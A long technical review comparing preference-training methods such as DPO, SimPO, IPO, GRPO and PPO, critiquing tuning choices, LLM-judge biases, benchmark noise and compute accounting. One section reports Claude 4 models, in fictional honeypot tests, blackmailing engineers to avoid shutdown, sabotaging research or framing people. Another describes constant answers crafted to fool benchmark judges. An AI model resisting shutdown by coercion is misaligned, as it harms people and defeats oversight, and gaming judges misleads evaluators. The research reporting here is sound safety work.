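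For the real models, nobody measured task difficulty separately from the results. Summarization counts as easy because the eight methods showed no gap, with win rates all between 87% and 93%, yet UltraFeedback counts as hard for Llama 3B because it showed no clear gap either. Almost any pattern could fit this explanation after the fact. A stronger test would be to train much larger models on UltraFeedback, where the gap should close again if the explanation is right. The largest chat model tested had 8 billion parameters.

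The amount of SFT also affected the ranking. The researchers repeated the 8B experiment with SFT on 1% to 100% of UltraChat. With about 10% of the data, every method reached at least 95% of the score it got with the full dataset. But with only 3%, ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO. A benchmark with a very small SFT dataset could therefore have shown no advantage for pairwise losses as a group.

### Methods that sample new answers

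All eight of those losses use a fixed dataset. Spangher and colleagues also included online methods, and trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. For each method, they searched over the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one setting specific to the method. They had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compare answers from each method's best model with the SFT model's answers on 200 prompts.

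| Method | Win rate, summarization | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, online version | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

In best-of-N cloning, the model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best one, and the model learns to imitate it. REINFORCE subtracts a baseline, the expected reward, from the actual reward.

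Spangher and colleagues list IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as consistently the best. The dialogue results don't support this for IPO, which did no better than the SFT model and scored 48% with a smaller judge. Most of the other differences near the top are too small to interpret. With 200 prompts, a gap of less than about nine points could plausibly be chance, and the researchers estimate that their judge was right only 70% of the time. PPO's 17-point deficit to GRPO on summarization is large enough to take seriously.

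That deficit may be due to incomplete tuning rather than to PPO itself. The search varied one setting specific to PPO, the sampling temperature, but not the batch size, which Xu and colleagues had found important for PPO on programming problems. A three-way grid gives each method a similar number of tries, but it leaves more settings untuned in a method with many components.

The grid may also have been too narrow for the top-scoring methods. On every task, GRPO, DPO and both versions of REINFORCE did best at a learning rate of one ten-millionth, the lowest value in the search, so their scores might rise at lower rates.

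Spangher and colleagues also use the name "DPO" for a version that collects new preferences during training, whereas the DPO in the other two benchmarks learns from a fixed set of pairs. The high win rates of their version are therefore evidence for online DPO, and they fit the earlier finding that DPO improves when it learns from newly sampled summaries.

Spangher and colleagues also use "beta" differently from standard DPO, as a separate weight that ties the model to the SFT model. The best value for their version of DPO was zero in two of the three searches. In the standard DPO loss, a beta of zero would make the loss log 2 for every pair, whatever the model did, and the model would learn nothing. Their beta values therefore don't carry over to ordinary DPO software.

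### SimPO at different model sizes

Li built a software framework, oxRL, in which methods share the code for loading models, preparing data, training and testing. Li used it to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 on problems from the training set of GSM8K. The preference methods used pairs of solutions that the models had generated, and SFT used reference solutions. Li then tested the models on 1,319 other GSM8K problems.

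Strict matching counts a correct answer only if it is in the expected format, while flexible matching also counts a correct number found elsewhere in the text. Li's main results use strict matching. In the table, the scores for the 1.5B model are averages over three seeds (except the score before training), and the others come from single runs.

| | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
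|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 10.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% | not reported |
| SFT | 54.4% | 18.0% | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 16.5% | 42.9% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | not run | not run | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 15.3% | not reported | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 6.9% | 40.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict matching, SimPO ranks last at 1.5B and 3B but first at 7B. Li attributes this reversal to model size. But before any training, the 3B model scored far below the 1.5B model, which can hardly reflect its mathematical ability. Under flexible matching, it scored 62.9%, so it usually had the right answer in the wrong format.

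Even whether training helped depends on the matching rule. SFT raised the 3B model's strict score by 7 points but lowered its flexible score by 19. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score even more.

At 7B, SimPO ranks first under strict matching but fourth under flexible matching, which puts DPO first. Flexible matching isn't always more accurate, though. SimPO's flexible score is 4.9 points below its strict one, so the flexible rule must have missed some correct, properly formatted answers, perhaps by picking up a later number. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points, or 11 problems out of 1,319. SFT falls from first place at 1.5B to last at 7B under both rules.

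Li agrees that formatting contributed to the reversal, but also considers the difference in how the models were trained. Li trained every weight in the smaller models but used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights, for the 7B model. To isolate the effect of LoRA, Li repeated three of the 3B runs with it and got nearly the same scores as with full training. The SFT and SimPO scores matched exactly, at 18.04% and 6.90%. Two different training procedures would rarely produce identical scores twice, so these runs are worth checking. Li lacked the hardware to test full training at 7B, the combination that matters most.

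A token-level version of GRPO scored highest at 1.5B, with 58.0%, but used about 12 times as much computation as SFT. Li didn't run it at 3B or 7B, and so didn't test whether online training keeps its lead in larger models. Another GRPO variant, CISPO, scored 5.2%, far below the untrained model. It clipped between 73% and 85% of its updates, which suggests that its clipping range didn't suit the task.

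#### The small spread on other tests

Li also tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. All five scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread of 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 points on GSM8K. Li describes the ranking as inverted because SimPO rose to second and GRPO fell to fourth. But with 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order could easily be due to chance.

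On three general reasoning tests, the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% for the model before training. Li concludes from these results that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. That is reasonable, but a test can't distinguish the methods when training barely changes the scores. The results don't show how DPO and GRPO would compare after training on competition problems or general reasoning.

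SimPO also accounts for more than half of the spread on GSM8K. Without it, the gap between the best and worst of the five methods is 8.9 points.

### Nineteen alternatives to DPO

In the largest part of the study, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, using five seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven alternatives scored higher and eight lower. ORPO scored highest (53.9%) and SimPO lowest (38.2%).

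With 19 comparisons, a few are likely to look good by chance. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points had a p-value of 0.013, so it wasn't significant. The only significant difference was SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points.

Li concludes that none of the variants improves on DPO. But a variant can fail this test because it is no better than DPO or because five runs are too few to detect its lead. Scores for the same method typically had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a variant would need a true lead of about 7.5 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold. Li puts the detectable difference at one point, which is far too low even for the uncorrected 5% threshold, where the true lead would have to be about 4.5 points.

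The experiment is good evidence against a huge advantage for any variant at these settings. It can't rule out a gain of three or four points, which would be larger than many of the improvements inventors report. ORPO might have such an advantage here because its loss includes SFT on the preferred answers, and SFT alone scored 54.4% at this size, slightly more than ORPO.

Li's summary ranks the factors by effect, with model size worth about 50 points and the loss function about one. The one-point figure is hard to reconcile with the data. After a bug fix that made different seeds produce different runs, DPO, IPO and KTO differed by up to 3.2 points at 1.5B and by 3.6 points at 7B.

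### Identical settings and equally good settings

Li gave all the methods in the main comparison the same learning rate, and gave DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO the same beta of 0.1. The paper describes the settings for the 20-loss comparison as each method's published defaults. For SimPO, 0.1 is far below the range of 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend and that the documentation for torchtune, a PyTorch training library, lists as typical.

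The same beta has a different effect in DPO and SimPO because DPO's loss uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while SimPO's uses the average per token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a given change in the model moves SimPO's score difference 1/200 as much as DPO's, so SimPO would need a beta of 20 to respond as strongly as DPO does at 0.1. These were also the values that performed best when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods for mathematics on Qwen 2.5 7B, in a search that included 0.1 for SimPO.

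A low β also makes SimPO's margin much harder to reach, because the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by γ/β, where γ is the margin setting.

| | Beta | Margin, γ | Required lead, γ/β | Probability ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, smallest lead | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Meng and colleagues, largest lead | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
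| Li | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 148 |

With Li's settings, a typical token of the preferred answer would have to become 148 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. Two plausible solutions to the same school problem will almost never differ that much. SimPO therefore keeps adjusting the model nearly as strongly on pairs it already ranks correctly, with no reference model to limit the changes. This could explain why SimPO left the 3B model worse than it started. The same settings worked so well at 7B, however, which is harder to explain.

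Li's comparison uses the same settings for every method. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead try to give each method equally good settings by searching for its best ones. Their best betas for Llama 8B range from 0.0003 for NCA to 1.0 for SimPO, a factor of more than 3,000, so no single value could have suited all eight methods.

A comparison with identical settings shows the effect of swapping one loss for another and changing nothing else. This is useful to a developer who can't do any tuning, and it reveals differences that come from the rest of the code. If a method does badly, though, the cause may be the loss or the shared settings. A comparison with individually tuned settings shows which loss can produce the better model for a given amount of tuning, which is what most claims of a "better method" mean.

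Li argues that leaving the methods untuned is realistic because many users rely on defaults, and doubts that tuning would change the conclusion about the variants. The argument about realism would hold if the comparison had used true defaults, with SimPO at 2.0 or 2.5.

Using the same learning rate for every method can produce different results from losses that are almost the same. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained the same model with each of six losses on the same data and compared the changes to its weights. SFT and two relatives, which filter the examples or weight them by reward, moved the weights in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means identical) but by different distances. If one of these methods beats another at a shared learning rate, a different rate might remove the gap. DPO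 moved the weights in a different direction altogether, which SFT would not match at any learning rate, and scored 93.5% on GSM8K, compared with 87% to 88% for the other methods.

Tuning each method individually also has a drawback, because an untried setting might be better than any that were tested. SimPO did best with a beta of 20, the highest value Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so a higher one may work better. The search also has to be repeated for new data. In Mahadik and colleagues' DPO experiments, the best setting for one dataset was the worst for another.

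Researchers can use a tuned benchmark to answer both questions if they publish every run. For instance, the Llama 3B grids include a beta of 0.1 for six of the eight methods. Comparing those runs at one learning rate would give a comparison like Li's, and comparing the best run of each method gives the tuned comparison.

### IPO in all three benchmarks

IPO is the only DPO variant in all three benchmarks, so it is convenient for tracing the disagreement. The scores below are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for chat, accuracy for mathematics, and win rates against the SFT model for Spangher and colleagues' two tasks.

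| Benchmark | Model and task | DPO | IPO | IPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3B, chat | 11.4% | 11.2% | −0.2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 8B, chat | 26.8% | 28.2% | 1.4 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 14B, mathematics | 32.8% | 32.3% | −0.5 |
| Li | Qwen 1.5B, school mathematics | 49.1% | 52.2% | 3.2 |
| Li | Qwen 7B, school mathematics | 83.9% | 81.4% | −2.5 |
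| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B, summarization | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B, dialogue | 69% | 51% | −18 |

The two methods' results are closest where the researchers tuned each method over a wide range. Li's larger differences, in opposite directions, come from the shared beta of 0.1. At that value, IPO's target gap is only 5. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best beta for IPO on Llama 8B was 0.001, which makes the target 500. A target that is too low for one model might be about right for another, so the change of sign between 1.5B and 7B doesn't necessarily mean that IPO gets worse with size.

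The 18-point gap in dialogue is harder to explain. Spangher and colleagues describe only their DPO as collecting new preferences, so a fixed dataset may have put IPO at a disadvantage, but then IPO should have trailed in summarization too. The gap may also come from how they picked the best runs. They filtered runs by reward and by word overlap with reference texts, and they warn that some models earned high rewards after collapsing into repetitive output. One such model, when asked for a summary, repeated a fragment of a word dozens of times. The filter may have kept a weak IPO run and discarded a better one.

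## How judges, answer length and scoring rules change the ranking

Benchmarks of many methods compare differently trained models on the same test. Researchers can see how much of a ranking comes from the scoring by keeping the trained models fixed and changing the test. This often changes scores by more than the gaps between training methods.

### Answer length

LLM judges tend to prefer long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model in AlpacaEval 2. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

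Their correction, which Meng and colleagues used in the SimPO experiments, starts with a logistic regression on the judge's choices. For each prompt, the log-odds that the model beats the baseline are

m + φ · tanh( ΔL / s ) + i

Here m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of ΔL. The term i allows for the baseline being better at some prompts than others. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the model's predicted chance of winning over all 805 prompts.

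Suppose m is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring i, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 · tanh(1) = 0.21, which is a 55% chance of winning. Correcting for length removes the second term, which leaves log-odds of −0.4 and lowers the chance to 40%.

Similar reversals happened on the real leaderboard. In March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, but its answers were almost twice as long. After correcting for length, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though that increase could be chance (p = 0.07).

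The correction assumes that readers want to compare models at equal length and that the regression can separate the judge's preference for length from real quality. If a model writes more on prompts where it has more useful content to give, the regression will attribute to length some wins that came from better content. Claude 2.1's raw score rose from 9.2% with concise answers to 24.4% with detailed ones, and its corrected score also rose, from 18.2% to 30.3%. Either the correction missed part of the length bias or the detailed answers were better.

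Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the length correction. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving only some of the best intact. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to short length. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

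A model can score well on the length-controlled test and still give long answers. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post, describes high-scoring PPO models as "extremely yappy" and warns against trusting AlpacaEval scores blindly.

### Constant answers that beat real models

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, got top scores on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench by submitting the same text for every prompt. They wrote text that confused the judge about which answers it was comparing.

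| Test | Constant answer | Best verified real model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction raised the constant text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short. Simpler tricks failed, with answers consisting only of self-praise winning less than 1% of the time.

Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such text by accident, so this result is mainly a warning about deliberate cheating. But it also shows that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena, which comes from ordinary chat models, is weak evidence about how the judge treats unusual output, such as the repetitive text some models produce after too much reinforcement learning.

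### Formatting

Newer judges have different biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers with the same content, where an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with a given feature, such as Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and bullet points), minus the share in which it chose the other answer.

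| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

For four of the five judges, formatting mattered more than length. The scores seem too large to be explained by Markdown making some answers easier to read. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The length correction in AlpacaEval 2 has no term for formatting, although Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include one.

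These biases can decide a comparison between two equally good methods. If ties count as half a win, a bias of b changes the favored method's win rate from 1/2 to (1 + b)/2. A method that writes much longer answers would beat an equally good one 72% to 28% with Llama as the judge, but lose 44% to 56% with Claude Sonnet 4. The test used only 50 pairs for length, so Claude's slight preference for short answers may be chance. The longer answers were also about 2.8 times as long, a bigger difference than most training methods would produce.

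The order of the two answers hardly affected these five judges, with bias scores of at most 0.04. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found that some still changed their choice when the answers swapped places, and that answer length swayed the judges even more.

### A judge that is right 70% of the time

Judges also make mistakes that favor neither side. Such mistakes pull every win rate toward 50%, which makes real differences harder to detect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula. If people prefer the model's answer on a share θ of prompts, the expected win rate from the judge is

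p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the chance that the judge is right when people prefer the model's answer, and q₀ is the chance that it is right when they prefer the baseline's. For a true win rate of 60% and a judge that is right 70% of the time in both cases, p is 0.6 · 0.7 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.54. A ten-point lead over an even split has shrunk to four points.

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing p from 50% at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about

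( ( 1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)) ) / (p − 0.5) )²

prompts. The table gives the result for a true win rate of 60%.

| Judge's accuracy | Expected win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 190 |
| 90% | 58% | 300 |
| 80% | 56% | 540 |
| 70% | 54% | 1,220 |
| 60% | 52% | 4,900 |

Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts for each comparison in their benchmark, citing a standard calculation with 80% power. That is almost exactly the number needed to detect a true win rate of 60% with a perfect judge. Their own judge was right about 70% of the time, so 200 prompts would detect a 60% win rate only about one time in five. Comparing two trained methods through their separate win rates against the SFT model would roughly double the number of prompts needed, unless the two methods' results on the same prompts are closely correlated.

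Their win rates also show that a single accuracy figure for the judge is too simple. If the judge were right exactly 70% of the time on every pair, even a model that was better on every prompt would average only 70%. But GRPO scored 75% on summarization, and DPO's 69% would imply a true win rate of almost 98%. The judge was probably more accurate when one summary was much better, or it favored some feature of the trained models' summaries. The figure of 1,220 prompts therefore applies best to close contests, which most need a careful test.

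A judge that agrees with human annotators 70% of the time may be no worse than a person. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that GPT-5-nano agreed with human annotators on 62% to 80% of comparisons, while the annotators agreed with one another on 69% to 77%. Some of the judge's apparent errors are therefore cases where people disagree.

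### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know q₁ and q₀, they can run the formula backwards:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the example above, this gives (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.6, the true win rate. To estimate q₁ and q₀, researchers need a sample of comparisons that both people and the judge have scored. Lee and colleagues tried this correction on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and it reduced the average bias for all six models they tested.

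The correction also widens the margin of error, since dividing by 0.4 multiplies the noise by 2.5. The 95% confidence intervals in that test were between 18 and 27 points wide. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the same correction gave 90% intervals between 76 and 96 points wide, which are useless in practice. Shifting the raw score by the judge's average error on the human-labeled sample instead gave intervals of 35 to 44 points. The differences between preference-training methods are usually much smaller than that.

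It may be better to use the human labels without a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval.

A judge's mistakes can reverse the order of two methods if its accuracy differs between models. If the judge is better than chance and equally accurate on every model, its mistakes only shrink the gap. Suppose method A truly beats the SFT model on 50% of prompts and method B on 55%. The judge recognizes 80% of A's wins but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B uses less formatting, and it recognizes 70% of the SFT model's wins in both cases. A then scores 55% and B scores 52%, so the worse method leads by three points. If researchers correct both scores with the error rates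 they measured on A, the results are 50% and 44%, which doubles the false lead to six points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which Mistral Large judged answers to biology exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's accuracy, measured as q₀ + q₁ − 1 (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect judge), was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately on each model, which takes much of the labor that a shared correction was supposed to save.

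### Mathematics tests with 30 questions

Scores on tests with known answers can be just as noisy. AIME 2024, a set of competition problems that researchers often use to test reasoning, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed for sampling answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Even at 5 points, two single runs of the same model would differ by 10 points or more about one time in six.

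They then varied other parts of the test.

| What changed | Largest effect reported |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens | 8 points |
| Computing cluster, same model and settings | 8 points |
| Evaluation software, same model and settings | 4.5 points |

Instruction-tuned models also did worse when the prompt lacked the chat template, the format in which they had learned to receive questions. A low limit on answer length cut scores by stopping some models before they reached an answer. The rule for recognizing a correct answer also changed the order of methods in Li's benchmark.

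Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models with the same software and settings suited to each, averaging ten runs on the smallest tests. Developers made all the models below by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
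| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The gains of 10% to 15% reported for the Open-RS models on several tests disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider DeepScaleR the only model in this group with solid gains across the tests. They suspect that II-Thought and FastCuRL overfitted to AIME 2024. That may be too harsh on FastCuRL, which gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, with a standard error of about 2 from variation between runs. But the runs all used the same 30 questions, and a different set of 30 could change the gap.

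Reinforcement learning did better when it started from models without instruction tuning. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500 and from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024, but by only 0.1 points on AIME 2025. Open Reasoner Zero, which started from plain Qwen2.5 7B, beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on five of six tests.

The researchers also conclude that SFT gives larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. But they compared whole training recipes, and only the SFT models learned from solutions written by larger models, so the better results could come from the data rather than the training method.

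### Chat scores and safety

More prompts and a better judge would make chat scores more precise, but the scores still wouldn't measure safe behavior. AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple, and a model can answer them well without having to choose between its goal and an ethical rule. Mahadik and colleagues found that even chat tests and tests with fixed answers favor different DPO settings, so safety tests may favor yet others.

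*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations without tools. This had worked for earlier models that people used mainly for chat. But when Claude 4 models acted on their own with tools in fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the behavior, mostly by using SFT on Claude Sonnet 4. Their main test averaged results from three "honeypots", scenarios in which the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after training on different data.

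| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Models trained on the two best datasets did equally well on this test. But training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of problems. The model trained on advice did best in the audits' overall category for misbehavior, although the advice data looked much less like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, showed a similar pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus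 4.5 in very different situations.

A researcher who chose between datasets by the honeypot score alone could choose the worse one. Training on test-like cases also makes the test less useful for finding problems, since the score improves while the wider behavior stays the same. The reason the advice worked so well is less clear. When the researchers left out the last step in preparing it, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%. Evidently the care taken with the answers mattered, as well as how much the training data differed from the test. Anthropic designed both the honeypots and the audits, and the audits cover a finite list of problems.

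The starting model can also affect what safety training teaches. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. A training method that looks safe on one starting model might therefore generalize differently when applied to another.

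### Training in one domain and testing in another

Karouzos and colleagues trained models on preferences from one domain and tested them in another, which most method comparisons don't do. In the summarization experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on human judgments of Reddit summaries, then used GPT-5-nano to compare Llama's summaries of Reddit posts and news articles with human-written ones.

| Method | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
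|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

On Reddit posts, DPO beat GRPO by 27 points and PPO by 46, but on news all three scored within two points of one another. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO specialize too much in their training domain, while GRPO avoids this. However, the news scores don't give a reason to prefer GRPO, because its score fell less than DPO's mainly as a result of having gained so little on Reddit. The pattern also did not appear in their second model, OLMo 3 7B, where DPO's scores in the two domains differed by about a point and GRPO scored 8.3 points lower on news than on Reddit.

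The data mattered more than the method. When a larger model wrote the preferred summaries of news articles, DPO's win rate on news rose to 78.5%, but the summaries became less varied. About 10% of the new summaries followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. An LLM judge that is shown one article at a time cannot detect this repetition.

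The judge's instructions also affected the results. Models that had learned from an engineering forum answered cooking questions in an engineer's style, and the judge's standard instructions led it to rate this as helpful. When the researchers told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style for the forum, DPO trained on engineering preferences fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while DPO trained on artificial preferences about cooking rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. The gap between them grew from 14 points to 21, although neither model had changed.

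Good transfer in summarization also didn't predict good transfer in safety. The safety experiment trained models on preferences about cybercrime and tested them on requests involving violence, counting the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation service did not flag. Llama scored 32.9% on violence before any training and only 39.5% after GRPO. On OLMo, KTO reached 76.5% and DPO 58.1% when both started without SFT. DPO could even undo earlier safety training. SFT on a larger model's safe answers had brought OLMo to 95.6% on violence, and adding DPO on the same kind of data lowered that to 63.1%. The moderation score is also flawed, because a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get 100%.

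## Comparisons across compute budgets and model sizes

Even with a good test, researchers have to decide how long to train each method before scoring it, because the method that scores higher after a short run may score lower after a long one. An "equal budget" can also mean several things. Ivison and colleagues, for example, gave DPO and PPO the same preference pairs from UltraFeedback, but by other measures their budgets were very different.

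| Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled pairs | 60,908 | 60,908 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 1 |
| Arithmetic operations per pair | 48NL | 32NL, including training the reward model |
| Training time | 9 hours | 3 days, plus about 10 hours for the reward model |

PPO needed a third less arithmetic than DPO but took nine times as long, on at least as many processors. The team could have tried nine DPO settings in the time of that one PPO run, so a comparison with equal tuning budgets would also look different.

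### Counting operations

Ivison and colleagues did not measure operations, so the figures in the table come from a standard rule that *sGPO* (2026) and many other papers use. For a model with N parameters, a forward pass, in which the model reads or writes text, takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N more operations, for a total of about 6N.

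For each pair, DPO trains the model on two answers, which takes 12NL operations, and runs the reference model forward on both, which takes another 4NL. The total is 16NL. PPO has more steps, but it samples only one answer per prompt in this setup. If all four networks are the same size, the cost of each sampled answer is:

| Step in PPO | Operations |
|---|---|
| Write the answer | 2NL |
| Score it with the reward model | 2NL |
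| Compute its probability under the reference model | 2NL |
| Estimate the expected score at each token | 2NL |
| Update the language model | 6NL |
| Update the value model | 6NL |
| Total | 20NL |

With the same number of prompts in each batch, a PPO step takes only 25% more arithmetic than a DPO step. DPO made three passes over the data, for a total of 48NL per pair. PPO made one pass, and training the reward model on both answers added 12NL.

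This count assumes that sampled answers are as long as those in the dataset and that PPO uses each answer for a single update. It leaves out the prompt and any computation that grows faster than the length of the text. Like the count in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), it also leaves out overheads such as data loading and communication between processors.

Small changes in procedure also change the total. Saving the reference model's probabilities after the first pass reduces DPO's total from 48NL to 40NL. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives GRPO's compute as 10N per token, or 12N if the software recomputes the probabilities of the sampled answers before the update. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) puts PPO at 14N per token. The 20N figure falls to 14N if we remove the reward model, which that paper's tasks don't need, and count one forward pass instead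 of two for both the language model and the value model.

### Why sampling takes so long

Generating answers accounts for a tenth of PPO's arithmetic, but Ivison and colleagues found that it took more than 95% of the training time. A model generates tokens one at a time, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 consecutive forward passes. When the model then trains on that answer, it can process all 1,000 tokens in a single forward and backward pass because they already exist.

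*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference in terms of work, the total number of operations, and depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen in order. Extra processors can share the work but can't shorten the chain. Sampling takes little work but has great depth. Each pass also has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce one token per answer, so the processors spend much of their time waiting.

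Comparing methods by training time partly measures how well the engineers arranged the sampling, because writing more answers at once makes better use of each pass through the model. When Ivison and colleagues had the model write 512 answers at a time instead of 64, training took 12 hours instead of 60, with the same total number of answers and updates. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, perhaps because the model had changed by the time it learned from the later answers in each batch.

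The gap in training time between two methods can depend on whether it is measured in elapsed time or processor-hours. In Li's benchmark, GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters took about 6 times as long as SFT but used 12 times as many processor-hours, because it ran on two processors instead of one.

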